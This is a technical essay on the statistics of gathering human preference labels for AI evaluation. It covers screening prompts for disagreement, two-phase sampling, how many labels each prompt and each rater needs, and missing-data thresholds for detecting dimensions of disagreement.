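Asking a few people is more direct than predicting from text. Suppose a researcher collects five pilot labels on each prompt and keeps the prompt only if they split 3 to 2. If a share p of all raters prefers one answer and q = 1 − p prefers the other, the prompt survives with probability 10p²q²:

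| Split among all raters | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.63 |
| 60/40 | 0.58 |
| 70/30 | 0.44 |
| 80/20 | 0.26 |
| 90/10 | 0.08 |
| 95/5 | 0.02 |

This rule removes most differences between a small minority and everyone else. Suppose the pool has 100 prompts on which one half of the raters always opposes the other half, and 100 on which a particular 10% always opposes the remaining 90%. Adding up the variances gives the even division a size of 25 and the minority's division a size of 9. Screening leaves about 63 of the first 100 prompts and 8 of the second, which reduces the sizes to 15.6 and 0.7. The even division was almost three times as large as the minority's before screening, and is 21 times as large afterward.

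The screen is more likely to keep a carelessly labelled prompt than one on which a minority holds a different view. If everyone agrees about a prompt but each rater picks the wrong answer a quarter of the time, the labels look like those from a 75/25 split. The screen keeps such a prompt with probability 0.35, more than four times the probability for a prompt on which 10% of people firmly hold a different view. Keeping every prompt with at least one dissenting label raises the probability to 0.41 for the minority prompt, but also to 0.76 for the carelessly labelled one.

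The pilot labels also make the selected prompts look more divisive than they are. Each one has a 40% minority among its five labels, even if only 10% of people would take that side. A researcher who pools these labels with later ones will overestimate the disagreement.

### When models agree and people don't

Using language models as the pilot raters costs much less than using people, and there is some evidence that models tend to disagree or be uncertain about the same items that people disagree on. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with each other much more on texts that human coders had classified differently. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models were less certain about questions on which human annotators agreed less.

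Model disagreement can also direct experts to difficult cases. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six models label 6,595 lines from tutoring sessions and asked experts to label and explain some of the cases on which the models disagreed most. Instructions revised with these explanations led to 64.9% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for instructions that experts had developed over six months. However, the labelling rules were unclear in these cases, and a hard case doesn't necessarily divide people by their values.

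Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that people agree. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in mathematics. Their kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 with one another, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus on the same 100 items. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that frontier models also agreed with each other more closely than human annotators did on ethical questions.

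*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested moral judgement more directly, with 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole. It compared the share of Reddit users who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of repeated model answers that did. The shares were close when people largely agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the shares differed by about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.3 for a panel of models from several companies, and the models often defaulted to a single verdict, usually "acceptable". If people split 50/50 and the panel splits 80/20, five verdicts from the panel have a 26% chance of splitting 3 to 2, compared with 63% for five people. Newer models may do better, but the comparison shows how a screen that relies on models can miss prompts that divide people.

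Zhang and colleagues describe a prompt that a screen based on disagreement between models would miss. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, but people may well disagree about whether an assistant should write it. Adding models from other companies helps only if they behave differently, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues had found that 21 models took largely the same side on everyday questions that divided people.

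### Two-phase sampling

A researcher can safely use an unreliable screen if a poor score lowers a prompt's chance of selection without reducing it to zero. Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling. In the first phase, they draw a large sample and measure something easy about every member. In the second, they draw a smaller sample from it for the harder measurement, and each member's chance of selection depends on the first measurement.

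Suppose the frame has 100,000 prompts and the researcher draws 10,000 at random. She runs several models and a text-based predictor on all 10,000 and flags the 2,000 that look most divisive. She then randomly draws 300 of the flagged prompts and 100 of the other 8,000, and has people label these 400.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in the first phase | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Labelled in the second phase | 300 | 100 |
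| Overall inclusion probability | 1 in 67 | 1 in 800 |
| Found to divide raters (invented) | 180 | 5 |
| Divisive prompts in the frame (estimated) | 12,000 | 4,000 |

She has found 185 divisive prompts, whereas a simple random sample of 400 would contain about 64. If the divisive prompts are split equally among four dimensions, with loadings of 0.3, each dimension has a size of about 4.2, compared with 1.4 in the random sample. With 100 raters, the threshold for detecting a dimension is 2, so the screening makes all four detectable.

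The share of divisive prompts in the researcher's sample, 46%, reflects how she selected the prompts. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) makes the same point about its own scenarios, which were designed to bring out differences in people's experience. Agreement on those scenarios was close to chance, and the paper attributes this to the sampling frame rather than to any failing of the annotators. The researcher can correct for her selection with inverse-probability weights, and she then estimates that 16% of prompts in the whole frame are divisive.

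She also learns that the screen misses an estimated quarter of the divisive prompts, which she couldn't have discovered by labelling only flagged ones. The estimate is rough because it depends on just 5 divisive prompts among the 100 unflagged ones she labelled. A 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged prompts that are divisive runs from about 2% to 11%, or from under 2,000 missed prompts to about 9,000. Because the weights are unequal, her 400 prompts estimate figures for the whole frame only about as precisely as 153 randomly drawn prompts would, by the approximation used for topics.

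If she flags the 2,000 highest-scoring prompts overall, nearly all of them may concern politics, so it's better to flag the top fifth within each topic. As with overlapping strata, it also helps to combine several screens, such as models, the text predictor and a small human pilot.

Five unflagged prompts are too few to reveal a dimension of their own. If they all load 0.3 on a dimension the screen misses, its size is 0.45, far below the threshold. But she can read the prompts, and if three are about what adult children owe their parents, she can draw more prompts on that subject from the frame and give them to the same raters.

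## How many labels does a prompt need before its disagreement can be measured?

In the two-phase example, the researcher knew which of her 400 prompts divided the raters. To find this out, she would need far more labels on each prompt than most datasets have. PRISM has one annotator per prompt, and datasets for language tasks often have three to five per item.

### Estimating the split on one prompt

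Suppose 70% of a population prefers one answer to a prompt and 30% prefers the other. Two people drawn at random disagree if the first is from the majority and the second from the minority, or the other way round. This happens 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

A researcher with K labels might estimate this rate by putting the observed shares into the same formula, but the result is too low on average. The formula treats the two labels as separate draws from the sample, so one time in K it compares a label with itself, and a label never disagrees with itself. Multiplying by K/(K − 1) corrects for this, and gives the share of pairs of different raters who disagree. For a 70/30 split, the estimates behave as follows:

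| Labels on the prompt (K) | Plain estimate, on average | Corrected estimate, on average | Typical error of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 42% | 32 points |
| 5 | 34% | 42% | 21 points |
| 10 | 38% | 42% | 13 points |
| 20 | 40% | 42% | 9 points |
| 100 | 42% | 42% | 4 points |

A single label (K = 1) gives no information about disagreement on its prompt, because the plain estimate is always zero and the correction divides by zero.

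The correction makes the estimate right on average, but the estimate for any one prompt can still be far off. If raters split 70/30 on a prompt, the true disagreement is 42%. With three labels, the corrected estimate is 0% if the raters are unanimous, which happens 37% of the time, and 67% otherwise. Averaging over 400 such prompts reduces the typical error to 1.6 percentage points. A dataset with three labels per prompt can therefore show how much people disagree overall, but not which prompts they disagree about.

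Ranking prompts by how divisive they are takes many more labels. If different people judge each prompt, a researcher needs about 290 labels per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting that one splits people 70/30 and another 80/20. At least ten people judged each of the shared prompts in Community Alignment, so the typical error in a prompt's disagreement rate is up to 13 percentage points. The same team's survey has about 5,000 labels per prompt, so its typical error is about half a point.

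These figures assume that the raters are a random sample of the population. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) makes the same assumption and points out that the amount of disagreement doesn't show its direction. If 20% of one group and 80% of another approve of an answer, both groups have the same amount of internal disagreement, although their majorities hold opposite views.

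### Finding a gap between two groups

To find such a gap, a researcher has to compare the groups' approval directly. Suppose 60% of one population and 40% of another approve of an answer. For a test at the usual 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the gap), the approximate number of labels she needs is:

labels per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, and q₁ and q₂ are the disapproval rates. For a gap between 60% and 40%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 labels from each population on that one prompt. A gap between 70% and 30% requires only 21 per group, while a gap between 55% and 45% requires 389. With five labels from each population, an exact test would detect the gap between 60% and 40% about one time in twenty.

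She needs even more labels if she tests many prompts. If the groups don't differ on any of 100 prompts, about five will still show a significant gap at the 5% level by chance. One remedy is to divide that level by 100, which raises the requirement from 95 labels per group to about 225.

In the hypothetical study of faith and authority, each relevant prompt had a loading of 0.3. If half the raters are at +1 on a dimension and half at −1, this loading means that roughly 64% of one half approve and 36% of the other half do. The researcher would need 44 labels from each half to detect the gap on one prompt, and she would have to know which half each rater belonged to.

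Someone looking for unnamed dimensions doesn't know this, and can learn it only from the same raters' judgements of other prompts. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates item difficulty from lasting differences between annotators and from patterns in how particular annotators relate to one another. In its case study, where annotators evaluated one another's labels, annotators' lasting tendencies and their consistent alignments with one another accounted for more of the disagreement than ambiguous items did.

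### Are twenty annotators enough?

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, found that measurements of polarization vary less as the number of annotators per item grows, but that the gains become marginal beyond about 20. Polarization is high when an item's ratings form separate peaks, such as many 1s and many 5s on a five-point scale. Their index compares the height of a secondary peak with that of the main one. They drew random samples of annotators from four datasets about toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers, and recorded how much the measured polarization varied between samples.

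Only two of the four datasets had more than about six annotators per item. Both are versions of DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, and most of their items weren't polarized. Divisive prompts may well need more than 20 labels. Whether a gain is marginal is also a matter of judgement. In the table for the 70/30 split, going from 20 labels to 100 reduces the typical error from 9 points to 4, and a researcher might think that worth paying for.

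Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also searched for items whose polarization no grouping of the annotators could explain. They tried groups of at least three people, and counted the polarization as explained if any group had none within it. In the two datasets with about five annotators per item, some comments had polarization that no grouping explained. They suggest that a relevant group may be missing when there are so few annotators. Small numbers alone can also produce this result. If five people give ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, any three of them will include two whose ratings are at least two points apart. With 50 people divided in the same proportions, it would be easy to find a group who all gave the same rating.

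Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos warn against pooling labels across items, even though researchers with few labels per item may want to, because polarization has a direction and opposite divisions can cancel out. Suppose only men find one comment toxic and only women find another toxic. Each comment divides the sexes cleanly, but in the pooled labels men and women appear to give the same mixture of ratings. A low-rank model can combine the comments without this cancellation because it gives each its own loading, positive for one and negative for the other.

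### Simulations that favour more labels per item

Several studies examine how to divide a fixed number of labels between items and raters so that two AI models can be compared reliably. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) simulates such comparisons with data modelled on five sets of human labels. In the simulation, each item has its own probabilities for the possible labels. The human labels and model A's outputs are drawn from those probabilities, while model B's outputs are drawn from the same probabilities with some random noise added. Model A is therefore better by construction, and the simulation tests how many labels it takes to show this.

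The researchers tried totals from 100 to 50,000 labels, with between 1 and 500 per item. For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough to find a significant difference on at least one metric, almost always with more than ten labels per item. But the best division depended heavily on the metric. Accuracy compares the most common human label with the model's most common output. Total variation compares the full shares of each label. The preprint of *Forest vs Tree* (2025) gives these results when noise makes up 30% of model B's probabilities:

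| Dataset | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: best K | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: best K | Items this leaves for total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| D3code (offensive language, 21 countries) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
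| Tweets about jobs, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

Suppose people split 70/30 on an item, model A also answers 70/30, and model B answers 60/40. With one human label and one output from each model, A matches the human 58% of the time and B 54%, so even A, which reproduces the human split exactly, looks wrong 42% of the time. With 100 of each, both models nearly always have the same most common answer as the humans, so accuracy hardly distinguishes them, and using more items is better. The answer shares distinguish them better, since A's differ from the human shares by about 5 points on average and B's by about 10.

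The best number of labels per item also depends on the statistic researchers want. For total variation on DICES, 80 labels per item gave the most significant difference, but 7 gave the narrowest confidence interval. For every metric except KL-divergence, the narrowest intervals came with ten or fewer labels per item.

These numbers are hard to turn into advice about hiring raters because of two features of the simulation. Each increase in K adds outputs from both models as well as human labels, so some of the benefit may come from measuring the models better. Some of the real datasets also had only five labels per item, so the results for 120 or 240 depend on the fitted distributions. The researchers say they haven't checked the results on newly collected data.

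In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) draw a rule of thumb from the findings, which is to collect more items to measure agreement with the majority and more raters to capture the range of opinion. They compare the choice to asking 1,000 people to try one meal each at a restaurant or asking 20 people to try the same 50 meals. The second option sounds ideal for finding out how tastes differ because each person tries many meals. The simulation doesn't model this, since it draws each label separately without tracking who gave it.

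An earlier simulation by the same group, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), needed far more labels. It used numerical ratings, gave every item its own average and spread, and slightly altered one model's ratings. The main metric was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating of an item and the human mean. Even with 1,000 items, detecting a significant difference between the models on this metric took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 labels in total. For a fixed number of labels, using up to 100 raters per item could help. Using more items instead of more raters worked better when the metric only counted the items on which each model came closer to the human mean.

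The figures of 1,000 labels in one study and 25,000 in the other are consistent, because the studies used different kinds of rating and the models they compared differed by different amounts. Smaller differences between models take more labels to detect, as do smaller gaps between groups, so neither figure is a general minimum.

### Keeping track of who gave each label

Homan and colleagues acknowledge that they treated ratings of different items as independent. In most real datasets, one person rates many items. A strict rater gives low scores throughout, and having that person rate more items won't average the strictness away.

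*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by resampling real labels. One version of DICES suits this because all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations. One procedure drew a new set of raters for each conversation, and the other used the same set for every conversation, which preserved each person's habits. The researchers again compared a good model with a worse one, this time randomly altering 30% of the worse model's responses.

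Tracking raters made differences harder to detect. With 5,000 labels, the p-value for accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045. With 1,000 labels, the best number of labels per conversation (K) for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100, which reduces the number of conversations from 25 to 10. The best K changed in the same way for a second measure of distance between label distributions, but stayed the same for accuracy and four other metrics. The researchers didn't try more than 100 labels per conversation, so the best K could be higher.

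In the tracked procedure, the same people rate every conversation, so K is also the total number of raters. Going from 40 to 100 labels per conversation therefore adds 60 people to the study, and any improvement may come from having more raters overall rather than more labels per conversation. Matrix sampling, in which each person rates only some of the conversations, can separate these two effects. For example, 100 people could each judge 10 of 100 conversations, giving 1,000 labels in total and 10 per conversation. Pandita and colleagues didn't test such a design, and they say their methods may need adapting for partly overlapping sets of raters.

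They also resampled the toxic comments, which groups of five people had rated in batches of 20. Keeping the batches together raised the best K for mean absolute error from 9 to 20. But each comment had only five real raters, so a sample of 20 includes each of them about four times. The result is therefore weak evidence about what 20 different people would add.

### Why single ratings worked better for ranking translations

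Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) made the opposite recommendation for machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. The systems translated the same 181 documents, and three translators rated each translation. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They called a ranking stable if every significant difference between systems in one simulated study was in the same direction in another.

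For a fixed number of ratings, they compared studies that rated each translation once with studies that rated each one twice but used half as many documents. Single ratings consistently gave more stable rankings. This follows from how averages behave. If M raters share the work equally, the uncertainty in a system's average score is roughly:

error variance = item variance / N + rater variance / M + remaining variance / (N × K)

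Rating every document twice instead of using twice as many documents leaves N × K unchanged but doubles the first term, with no compensating gain if the number of raters stays the same. K matters in its own right only when the researcher does something more complicated than averaging, such as comparing the shares of each label on every item, as total variation does.

The formula also suggests why it matters how items are assigned to raters. Rankings were much more stable when one person rated all the systems' translations of a document, because a strict rater then lowered every system's score. In the English–German data, rankings were roughly twice as stable this way as when translations were assigned freely. A rater who chooses between answers to the same prompt makes a similar comparison.

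Riley and colleagues tested only one or two ratings per item, with trained experts, and warn that other settings may differ. They cite an earlier study of ratings by non-expert crowdworkers, which concluded that each translation needed at least 15 ratings for an accurate score. An error in one translation's score matters much less if the only goal is to rank translation systems over a whole set.

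### What carries over to finding dimensions

None of these studies tested whether a choice of N and K recovers the dimensions on which people differ. The simulations by Homan and colleagues and in *Forest vs Tree* had no such dimensions to recover, because the programs set each item's label probabilities and then drew every label independently. A simulated person who gave an unusual answer to one item was therefore no more likely to give an unusual answer to another. The resampled DICES ratings keep the patterns in real people's answers, but the metrics measure how close a model comes to the group, not who agreed with whom.

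Their recommendations can also be unsuitable for this purpose. For the third question about job tweets, the best division for total variation left a single item, and an analysis of one column can't find a dimension, however many labels it has. The ten DICES conversations would be better, since 100 raters can be enough to detect a dimension from ten prompts, as in the separate analysis of the office prompts. But ten prompts can't cover many topics, so most of the differences between people couldn't appear.

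The translation study also doesn't show that one label per prompt is enough. Its raters were looking for errors, and the researchers treated differences between raters mainly as noise to average out, whereas a researcher interested in values wants to study those differences.

The estimates for single prompts do apply when a researcher makes claims about particular prompts. After finding a dimension, she will probably read the prompts with high loadings, and she may want to report that religious raters preferred one answer to a question about grief. If 60% of religious raters and 40% of other raters prefer that answer, she needs about 95 labels from each group to have a good chance of confirming the difference. She doesn't need this precision on every prompt to find the dimension, because a low-rank model combines each rater's judgements across many prompts.

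She does need to know which labels came from the same person. Suppose she has 100 prompts with ten labels on each. Ten people might have judged all 100 prompts, or 1,000 people might have judged one prompt each. If the raters are random samples of the same population, both designs measure the split on any one prompt equally well, but the second can't show whether people who disagree about grief also disagree about weddings.

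## How should a fixed labelling budget be divided between more prompts and more labels on each?

A researcher who can pay for 100,000 labels could collect 500 on each of 200 prompts, or 100 on each of 1,000. The longer list covers more topics, but fewer people then judge both prompts in any given pair, which makes it harder to see which disagreements are correlated.

### Giving each person a random part of the list

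Psychologists have used matrix sampling since at least the 1950s. Lord (1961), in *Estimating Norms by Item Sampling*, asked whether it is better to give a 70-item test to 100 people or to give 1,000 people 7 items each. Both plans produce 7,000 answers. On real data, the second plan usually gave a slightly better estimate of how scores were distributed among the 1,000 people.

His result doesn't apply to finding dimensions. Under the first plan, 100 people answer any given pair of items, but only about 9 do under the second.

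Synthetic Aperture Personality Assessment (SAPA) applies matrix sampling to the structure of personality. It is named after a technique in radio astronomy that combines signals from scattered telescopes to get the resolution of a much larger one. Revelle, Condon and colleagues write in *Web and phone based data collection using planned missing designs* that they would like answers to 400 to 600 items, but a typical person will answer no more than 40 to 75. Their website therefore shows each visitor random items in sets of 25. Visitors can stop when they like, and they get feedback on their personality in return for answering.

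The researchers calculate the covariance of each pair of items from the people who answered both. In their example, 10,000 people each answer a random tenth of 500 items, so about 1,000 people answer each item and about 100 answer both items in any pair. The researchers then factor-analyse the table of covariances as if it came from complete data.

They can also correlate two scales that nobody answered in full, because the covariance between two sums of items is the sum of the covariances between the items. Two 16-item scales have 256 such covariances, and their errors partly cancel out. In simulations by Revelle and colleagues, correlations between scales became much more precise as the scales got longer, especially when most answers were missing. Revelle and colleagues recommend the method for samples of at least 200 people.

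In one SAPA project, 23,681 people answered random subsets of 696 items from several personality inventories. If each person had answered 75 items, about 270 people would have answered each pair. Even so, Revelle and colleagues report no clear number of factors. The most interpretable solutions had 3, 5 and 15 factors, and the factors in the larger solutions weren't simply subdivisions of those in the smaller ones. Missing answers may not be the cause, since the inventories came from rival theories of personality. The researchers also say their factor structures closely resemble those from a group of 800 to 1,000 people who had each answered many of the same items.

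### Counting the raters that two prompts share

If M raters each judge a random R of N prompts, the chance that a given rater judges the first prompt in a pair is R/N. The chance that the same rater also judges the second is (R − 1)/(N − 1). This gives:

expected raters per pair = M × R × (R − 1) / (N × (N − 1))

Suppose 2,000 raters judge 50 prompts each, which uses the full budget of 100,000 labels. With 200 prompts, about 123 raters judge both prompts in any given pair. With 1,000 prompts, only about 5 do. Using five times as many prompts therefore divides the number of labels on each prompt by 5 and the number of raters shared by each pair by about 25.

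Neither 123 raters nor five is enough to learn much from a single pair of prompts. Two prompts with a loading of 0.3 on the same dimension correlate at 0.08, while the typical error in a correlation is about 0.09 with 123 raters and 0.5 with five. An analysis finds the dimension by combining all the pairs. Each rater judges 1,225 pairs, so both designs produce 2.45 million paired judgements, but the longer prompt list requires estimating five times as many loadings from them.

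### The detection threshold when most labels are missing

With complete data and a noise variance of 1, principal component analysis can detect a dimension if its size, the sum of its squared loadings, exceeds √(N/M). If a share f of the N prompts brings out the dimension, all with the same loading, its size is f × N × loading².

To see what missing labels do, suppose the researcher subtracts each prompt's average from its labels and fills the empty cells with zeros. If raters fill a tenth of the cells, each column's variance falls to a tenth of its former value. The covariance between two columns falls to a hundredth, because a rater contributes to it only by judging both prompts. After she rescales the columns to their original variance, the covariances are a tenth of what they were. In general, random gaps multiply the size of a dimension by the share of filled cells, R/N. The condition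 becomes:

f × R × loading² > √(N/M)

Since N × K equals M × R, this is the same as:

loading² × f × √(K × R) > 1

The table gives results for prompt lists of different lengths, always with 2,000 raters who judge 50 prompts each. At a loading of 0.3, the smallest detectable share rises from about 7% with 200 prompts to about 16% with 1,000.

| Prompts (N) | Labels per prompt (K) | Raters per pair | Smallest detectable share | Prompts from a topic with 1% of the universe |
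|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 495 | 5% (5 prompts) | 1 |
| 200 | 500 | 123 | 7% (15 prompts) | 2 |
| 500 | 200 | 20 | 11% (56 prompts) | 5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 16% (158 prompts) | 10 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 1 | 22% (445 prompts) | 20 |

If each prompt brings out only one dimension, the 200-prompt list can contain at most 13 detectable dimensions of this strength, and the 1,000-prompt list at most six. At a loading of 0.6, the smallest detectable shares are a quarter as large, so a dimension can be detected if 4 of the 200 prompts, or 40 of the 1,000, bring it out.

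By the same formula, Lord's preferred plan would be worse for finding dimensions. If 1,000 people answer 7 items each, a dimension with loadings of 0.3 has to appear in 42% of the items to be found, compared with 13% if 100 people answer all 70 items.

### How far to trust the formula

Two published results lead to the same condition. Ipsen and Hansen (2019), in *Phase transition in PCA with missing data*, used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not a rigorous proof. They found that filling half as many cells halves the strength of the dimension relative to the noise, which does as much damage as losing three-quarters of the raters. This contradicts the common view that missing data work like a smaller sample. *OptShrink* (2013), which presents a method for recovering a low-rank table from noisy data, proves a theorem with the same threshold. In a simulation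 with a 400-by-400 table, a particular pattern was lost once fewer than a quarter of the cells were filled, as the theorem predicted.

Ipsen and Hansen's formula fit real data less consistently. Across five datasets, it was accurate for photographs of faces and images of clothing, less so for handwritten digits and gene activity when many entries were missing, and poor for a table of which ingredients appear in which recipes. The recipe table most resembles a label matrix because its entries are all yes or no. However, some ingredients appeared in only one recipe, so their columns hardly varied. A label matrix would have a similar problem with prompts on which nearly everyone agrees, but not with prompts that divide people.

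In these tests, most of the curves for real data had at most 80% of the entries missing. The 200-prompt design leaves 75% of the matrix empty, but the 1,000-prompt design leaves 95% empty, so its figure of 16% is more speculative than the 7% for the 200-prompt design. Both figures also assume that every cell is equally likely to be empty, which is clearly false on Community Notes, where people choose what to rate.

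As with complete data, a dimension that barely passes the threshold is poorly estimated. If 20% of prompts have a loading of 0.3, the formula from Ipsen and Hansen gives a squared overlap between estimated and true loadings of 0.79 with 200 prompts, but only 0.25 with 1,000 prompts.

A stronger dimension can overcome random gaps in the label matrix, but this isn't true of every analysis. Suppose the researcher also wants to relate people's labels to their answers on a values questionnaire, and gives each rater a random 30% of the questions. Gjølbye, Kargaard and colleagues (2026), in *Missing-Data-Induced Phase Transitions in Spectral Partial Least Squares*, studied a common method of finding directions that two tables share. In their model, gaps in the questionnaire tilt the estimated direction away from the true one. With twice as many raters as questions, the squared overlap between the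 two levels off at about 0.46, however strong the link between the tables. The model assumes that the questionnaire answers contain no noise and that the questions are uncorrelated. Even so, this result is a good reason to use a questionnaire short enough for everyone to complete.

### What the extra prompts are for

The shortest list is always best by the threshold alone, but it can cover small topics poorly. A topic that makes up 1% of the prompt universe gets 2 of 200 prompts under proportional sampling, and a simple random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of missing it altogether. Two prompts are also too few to separate the topic from the peculiarities of those prompts, while the ten on the longer list might be enough.

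Neither list would reveal a dimension that appears only in that 1%, but the longer list doesn't lose information about the topic as a whole. Across all 2,000 raters, the longer list produces about 220 cases of one rater judging a pair of prompts from the topic, and the shorter list produces about 123. The longer list does worse in a blind search because it requires working out which of the 1,000 prompts belong together.

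If the researcher knows which prompts belong together, she can analyse each topic separately. The share f is then 1, provided every prompt on the topic brings out the dimension. R is the number of prompts on that topic that a typical rater judges. Suppose she includes 25 prompts on each of 40 topics, with 100 labels on each prompt, and a rater judges an average of 1.25 of the 25. The left-hand side of the condition is then 0.09 × √(100 × 1.25) = 1.01, just above the threshold. A blind search of the same data would need 158 prompts.

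With five prompts on each of 40 topics, the left-hand side is 2.25, although the theory is only a rough guide for so few columns. The 200-prompt list is still better for detecting a difference within a known topic, but its conclusions about that topic depend more on which prompts she picked. If loadings within a topic have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a typical error from the choice of prompts alone of 0.09 over five prompts and 0.04 over 25.

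A short list of prompts is therefore better for a first search for broad differences. A long list makes more sense for identifying which topics bring out a difference, provided the researcher has grouped the prompts beforehand. Several designs can reduce the conflict between these aims.

### A shared core and rotating blocks

One option is to have everyone judge the same core of prompts, and to give each person a random selection of the rest. Suppose all 2,000 raters judge 20 core prompts, plus 30 of the other 980. The numbers of shared raters are then very uneven:

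| Pair of prompts | Raters per pair |
|---|---|
| Both in the core | 2,000 |
| One in the core, one outside | 61 |
| Both outside the core | 1.8 |
| Any pair, if there were no core | 4.9 |

The core gives a good estimate of each rater's position on the dimensions it covers, and the researcher can then see how each of the other prompts relates to those positions. But a dimension that the core misses becomes harder to find. To be found, a dimension with loadings of 0.3 must appear in about 26% of the prompts outside the core, up from 16% with no core. If the researcher fills the core with prompts about faith and politics because she expects people to differ over them, she is likely to find those differences and miss others. The fixed list of opening prompts in Community Alignment carries a similar risk.

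Another option is to keep groups of prompts together. International school tests such as PISA do this with balanced incomplete blocks. The organisers divide the questions into blocks and give each pupil a few blocks, choosing the combinations so that every pair of blocks appears together equally often. For the 1,000 prompts, the researcher could make 40 blocks of 25 and give each rater two whole blocks. Two prompts would then share 100 raters if they were in the same block, but only two or three if they were in different blocks.

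If each block covers one topic, she can find quite narrow dimensions by analysing the blocks separately, because six prompts with a loading of 0.3 are enough within a block. But she might find one dimension in the block about religion and another in the block about work, and have only two or three people who judged both blocks from whom to work out whether the dimensions are the same. Mixing topics within blocks would link the topics, but it would also spread each topic's prompts across blocks, making narrow dimensions harder to detect. Fixed blocks also keep the same prompts close together, so if an upsetting prompt affects how people judge the next few, those prompts may correlate for that reason. Shuffling the order within each block reduces this effect.

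The two designs can be combined by using a short core of prompts to link blocks that each cover one topic. The core can only link differences that its own prompts reveal, so it should include a few prompts from as many topics as possible.

### More prompts from each rater

The number of paired judgements grows with roughly the square of the number of prompts a person judges. For a fixed number of labels, it is therefore better to ask more of fewer people. The following designs all use 100,000 labels on 1,000 prompts:

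| Raters (M) | Prompts per rater (R) | Raters per pair | Smallest detectable share at a loading of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 25 | 2.4 | 22% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 11% |
| 500 | 200 | 20 | 8% |

If 500 raters each judge 200 prompts, the 1,000-prompt list is almost as sensitive as the 200-prompt list was with the original 2,000 raters. The study also needs only a quarter as many people, which saves on recruitment.

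But raters get tired, and one who has stopped reading carefully by the hundredth prompt may choose the longer answer from then on. That habit could then show up in the analysis as a dimension. Splitting the work into several sessions helps, although some raters won't come back, and those who do may have unusual views or patience. Having fewer raters also makes small groups harder to study. If 1% of the population holds some view consistently, a random sample of 2,000 includes about 20 such people, and a sample of 500 about five.

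Letting people stop when they like, as SAPA does, gives those who answer the most items a disproportionate influence. Someone who answers 25 items contributes 300 pairs of answers, while someone who answers 100 contributes 4,950, more than 16 times as many. If people who answer more items tend to share a particular outlook, the covariances will mostly describe people with that outlook. A researcher can weight each person's pairs to reduce this influence, though this makes the estimates less precise.

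### Adding labels after a first round

The researcher could first collect a few labels on every prompt and then decide where to add more. Suppose 1,200 raters each judge 50 of the 1,000 prompts, so that every prompt has 60 labels. She then drops the prompts on which nearly everyone agrees and chooses 100 of the others, spread over many topics. The remaining 800 raters each judge 50 of these, which adds 400 labels per prompt. In this second round, a dimension with loadings of 0.3 needs to appear in only 8 of the 100 prompts to be detected.

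However, anything the first selection leaves out stays hidden. If a dimension appears in 30 of the original prompts but only three of them reach the second round, the extra labels won't reveal it.

She could instead choose the prompts with the highest estimated loadings, but those estimates are very noisy. Even if she knew every rater's position exactly, a loading estimated from 60 labels would have a typical error of about 0.13. Among 1,000 prompts with no loading at all, about 20 would appear to have a loading of at least 0.3 in either direction. She might then spend her second round studying a dimension that appeared only by chance. Estimating the loadings again from the second-round labels alone would expose most of these mistakes, but it would not recover the prompts she wrongly left out.

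Freedman describes a related way to add raters to an existing study. The system learns its dimensions once from a large dataset. Later, new people answer a small, carefully chosen subset of the original questions, and the system estimates only their positions on those dimensions. This takes few labels and allows for changes in how many people hold each view, but it can't capture a new kind of disagreement that the original dimensions don't cover. Freedman tested the idea with simulated annotators from different centuries, so we don't yet know how well a small set of questions works for real people.

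### Letting similar prompts share labels

All the designs so far treat prompts as unrelated columns. If a program can detect from their text that two prompts are similar, labels on one can help estimate the other's loading, even if no rater has judged both.

*LoRe* (low-rank reward modelling) calculates loadings from embeddings. In the paper's tests, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The model learns one weight per number for each of five dimensions, or about 20,000 weights in total, whether the study has 1,000 prompts or a million. An ordinary low-rank model has to learn five more loadings for every prompt added.

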